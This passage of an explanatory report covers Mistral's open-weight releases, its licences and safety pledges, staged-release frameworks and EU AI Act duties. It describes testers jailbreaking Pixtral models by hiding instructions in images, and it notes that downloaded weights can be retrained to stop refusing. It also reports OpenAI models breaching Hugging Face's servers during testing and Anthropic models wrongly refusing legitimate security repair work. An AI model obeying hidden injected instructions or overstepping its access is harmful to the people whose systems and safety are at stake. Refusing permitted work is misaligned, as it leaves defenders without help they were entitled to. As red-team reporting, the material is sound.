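- Red: the model crosses a line set in advance, for example on biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

The developer is supposed to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, which may be much worse than the version it publishes. The amount of testing needed depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only a simple evaluation.

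Tse and colleagues limit the framework to models near the frontier, so it would not have covered Mistral 7B, which was far behind GPT-4. If it had, the model would have needed only the lighter treatment. However, they expect documentation and basic safety practices even in the green zone. By that standard, Mistral could reasonably have given everyone the weights at once, but it should have included some documentation.

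Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as more cautious. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the weights came last, after the safety evaluations. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's description of its own good practice.

One developer's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure what Anthropic's risk tests do, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but the comparison shows how little developers coordinate. OpenAI had faced a similar problem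 with GPT-2.

Judging each release by its marginal risk is also difficult because the baseline can rise with every release. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when every release looks acceptable on its own. GPT-2 is a harmless example. OpenAI was more inclined to publish the full model because its credibility score was 6.91, only 0.19 points above the previous version's 6.72. But OpenAI had itself published that previous version in August, and the full model scored 0.84 points above the version before that, which had scored 6.07. Mistral 7B's marginal risk likewise looks small largely because Meta had already released Llama 2.

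### Who cites the release

The magnet link's reputation seems to come mainly from journalists, newsletter writers and people on Twitter. 404 Media and Clark drew attention to the model's lack of safeguards, which supporters of effective accelerationism admired.

Policy writers were already able to discuss LLaMA, which had also spread by torrent. Before Mistral 7B was released, Blumenthal and Hawley complained in a letter that LLaMA had become available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published its paper on open-sourcing highly capable models in the same month as Mistral's release, so the paper can hardly have drawn on the case. Basdevant and colleagues cite the paper for the argument that restricting access to open models is a key way to reduce their risks.

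Later papers mention Mistral, but for other reasons. Kapoor and colleagues list it among important open models, and use the first LLaMA to show that limits on who may have a model are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues discuss Mistral's commitment to open weights and its role in France's AI ambitions, and criticise the company for not publishing a safety framework as extensive as those of its competitors.

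LLaMA is probably a more useful example than Mistral's release for most policy writers, because Meta set a condition and it failed. Mistral's release can show what happens without conditions, but not whether any particular condition would have worked. A few documents are not enough to establish how often policy writers cite the magnet link.

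## Have Mistral, other developers and the law added conditions since?

Mistral has added conditions since 2023, but most of them protect its sales. It posted bare magnet links for at least two more models, but kept some better ones closed or limited who could use them commercially. In October 2026 it let outsiders test its largest model for three weeks before publishing the weights. EU law now requires a developer to describe its training data, which Mistral never did for Mistral 7B.

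### The magnet link becomes a habit

On 8 December 2023 Mistral tweeted another torrent link with no explanation. The 87 GB download contained Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token and so runs faster than a model of the same size that uses them all. Mistral published a full write-up three days later, a longer gap than for Mistral 7B. Willison called the bare link "a neat marketing trick they've used in the past" in *Mixtral of experts*.

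Other observers agreed. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told VentureBeat that Mistral was "well-known" for releasing models without a paper, blog post or press release. Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, thought the aim was to create buzz. The timing helped because Google had launched its Gemini model that week with a polished video that critics called staged.

In April 2024 Mistral again released a model through a raw magnet link, this time Mixtral 8x22B, a 281 GB download. Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, called this the company's "now standard operating procedure" and had to rely on Twitter rumours for how much text the model could handle at once.

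By then Mistral was no longer releasing its best work as torrents. When it documented the first Mixtral, the company was also opening a waiting list for a paid service that included Mistral-medium, a closed model it considered competitive with GPT-4. The free models therefore also served as advertising for a better, paid one.

### Licences that protect revenue

In July 2024, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, a top model, but kept the commercial rights. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that the licence allowed only research and other non-commercial use, and that businesses could pay to use the model through Mistral's API, its hosted service for developers. Mistral's documentation confirms the research licence.

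After that, Mistral used both permissive and more restrictive licences. It released the base and instruct versions of Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and used the same licence for Small 4 in March 2026 (Mistral, 2026). Six weeks later it released Medium 3.5 under a licence that it describes in the model card as a modified MIT licence "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". Mistral also lists the licence as modified MIT in its documentation (Mistral, 2026).

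| Model | Date | How Mistral released it | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Magnet link, then documents within a day | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Magnet link, then a write-up after three days | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral-medium | December 2023 | Paid service only | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Magnet link | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Public weights | Research and non-commercial use |
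| Large 3 | December 2025 | Public weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Public weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Public weights | Modified MIT, with exceptions for large companies |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Hosted preview, then public weights after 23 days | Modified MIT, with exceptions for companies that host models |

The restrictions mostly determine who has to pay Mistral. A non-commercial licence doesn't restrict a person who wants harmful instructions for private use, and a revenue limit affects only companies that are easy to find. They therefore limit misuse less than the list of banned uses in Llama 2's licence, which was already hard to enforce.

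Mistral's return to Apache 2.0 for Large 3 did not satisfy people who wanted the training data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index on the day of the release, accused Mistral of "open-washing", or presenting open weights as open source. He noted that the company had recently signed a letter championing open data. The index's entry, *Mistral Large 3*, records no information about the data for pretraining or fine-tuning.

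The record on Mistral Medium 3 is much the same. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, written for the December 2025 edition of its transparency index, gave the company zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and energy. Mistral could score zero even where it had disclosed something relevant. For example, its terms of service explain when it trains on customers' conversations, but the assessors wanted to know which products supplied the most data. However, Mistral did not disclose even the size of the training dataset.

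### Safety pledges and a bad test

Mistral's first safety measures followed Mensch's view that the maker of an application is responsible for its safety. In November 2024, Mistral AI launched a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories of unwanted content, and the company described such "system level guardrails" as critical. The service also screens Mistral's own chatbot.

The company's child-safety pledge goes further, because it applies to the models themselves. Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to releasing models after training and evaluating them for child safety, testing repeatedly whether they will produce sexual material involving children, launching in phases while watching for abuse, and including a child-safety section in its model cards. Releasing an untested model through a magnet link alone would break several of these promises. Mistral made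 the pledge in 2024 with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. The page still contains the placeholder "insert Thorn resource here" where a reference should be.

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported on Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that accept images. According to Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, Enkrypt tried 500 prompts and found the models 60 times more likely to produce child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were also 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers got the harmful answers by hiding instructions in image files.

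Davies gives no underlying rates for the factor of 60, which could be this large simply because the comparison models almost never failed. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells protection against such failures. But the testers reached both models through hosted services, one at Amazon and one at Mistral, so they didn't have to download the weights or remove any safeguards to get these answers.

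Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and was partnering with Thorn on this kind of testing. Thorn told Davies that it was not working with Mistral on any such tests, although the two were in discussions. Mistral may have run its own tests, but the model card for Medium 3.5, published about a year later, contains benchmarks and instructions for running the model and no child-safety section.

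Mistral also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish policies on severe risks by February 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these policies as sets of if-then commitments, under which a company applies safeguards it chose in advance if a model's abilities cross a certain threshold. Mistral had still not published such a policy by May 2025.

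### Large 4 reverses the order

Mistral introduced Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, it said, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would try to break the model, using a version with less moderation and greater hacking abilities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October. With Mistral 7B in 2023, the public received the weights first and tested the model afterwards.

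Mistral reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, on average, against about 95% for the preview and 94% for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The prompts came from three published benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the test, unlike the 2023 test, which used 175 unpublished prompts. But Mistral had noticed during the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. It released the weights anyway and planned to improve the safeguards over the following months.

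That plan works much better for a hosted model. Mistral can update the version on its own servers for everyone at once, but people who run the weights themselves have to download the new version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The model also changed during the tests. Three weeks of further training raised its score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Findings from the first days may therefore not hold for the version Mistral published.

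Mistral defends publishing by arguing that defenders need a model that will do security work. In one test, a model must reproduce a real security flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to a Chinese open-weight model. These were false refusals, like refusing a question about killing a Python process, but with more at stake.

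Mistral now also uses the irreversibility that critics had complained about as a selling point. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access" in this way. This benefits a bank or hospital that depends on a model, but it also means Mistral can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

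Large 4's licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and companies can run it internally or build it into their products. But any company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for all commercial use. KIberblick points out that the boundary is vague for products that let customers write prompts with few restrictions. Like Medium 3.5's licence, Large 4's mainly protects Mistral's own business.

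### Two other ways to publish weights

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it instead tested what someone could achieve by training the model further for harmful purposes. This test suits open weights better than counting refusals does, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

According to Zhang's summary of the biology results, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological risk and went ahead with it.

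The test did not stop the release, but it gave the public a measure of the model's marginal risk compared with models people could already download. Mistral published nothing similar for Mistral 7B. Zhang cites the researcher David Krueger's warning to Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal a danger but cannot establish that a system is safe.

The Swiss project Apertus, led by two universities and a national computing centre, attached a different condition. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which came out in October 2026 under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Mistral 7B. But users must accept an acceptable-use policy to download it from the official page, and the site records their acceptance.

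The gate does little to restrict access, because Apache 2.0 allows anyone who has passed through it to post a copy elsewhere. It is more useful for letting the developers send updates, including warnings about faults, to people who deploy the model. Mistral had no way of knowing who had downloaded its torrent. The project also documents far more than Mistral does, publishing its training data, code and methods. Before the release, its researchers tried to get the model to give harmful answers on weapons, hacking, disinformation and other subjects.

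### Could a bare link meet EU law now?

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, the date given in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that posted only a magnet link to a new model of Mistral 7B's size in December 2026 would not avoid these duties by offering the weights as a free download.

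The company first has to work out whether its model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use an indicative threshold: a model that generates text probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with Mistral 7B's 7.24 billion weights gives these results:

| Training text | Operations | Position |
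|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, as for Llama 2 | 8.7 × 10^22 | Just below the threshold |
| 2.3 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^23 | At the threshold |
| 8 trillion tokens, the volunteer's guess in *mistral-7B-v0.1* | 3.5 × 10^23 | Well above it |

Nobody outside Mistral can say which row is closest for the original model. A new model of similar size would almost certainly exceed the threshold, because developers now train small models on much more text. The first Apertus model with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

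Providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise exempts open-source models from its transparency chapter but applies its copyright chapter to all models.

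To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A link to the weights alone is not enough. Mistral's torrent included settings from which an engineer could work out the architecture, but the licence and instructions came later. Under today's rules, Mistral would have had to provide all four kinds of documentation during those first hours. Once the blog posts and code were online, it could probably have claimed the exemption.

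It would still have needed the copyright policy and the summary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a good copyright policy under the code means that developers collect only lawfully accessible web pages, respect websites' machine-readable requests not to copy them, and give copyright holders somewhere to complain. The summary does not have to include the data itself, so Mistral could comply and keep its datasets private, but it could no longer just answer that the data is not public.

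Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign the EU's code of practice and that Meta had refused. The European Commission also lists Mistral as a signatory. Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that it adds no duties to those in the AI Act. Mistral released Large 3 four months later, so the model needed a training summary, yet the European Open Source AI Index found no information on its data. The raters may have missed a document or thought it too vague to count. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

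None of this would have dealt with Röttger's complaint. A company could publish a copyright policy and a training summary without mentioning that its instruct model answers most harmful requests. The Act requires safety testing only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. A model of Mistral 7B's size would have to be trained on about 230 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

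Large 4 is a much closer case. It uses 52 billion weights for each token, so it would cross that line if trained on about 32 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as the first Apertus models. Mistral had not yet published its detailed technical report when it released the weights. If Large 4 is over the line, Mistral must assess, reduce and report on serious risks, whatever the licence. Even if the model is below the line, the company probably could not claim the open-source exemption, because some businesses need its permission to use the model.

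The original Mistral 7B and both Mixtral models released by torrent have a different deadline. The Act, as adopted, gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.
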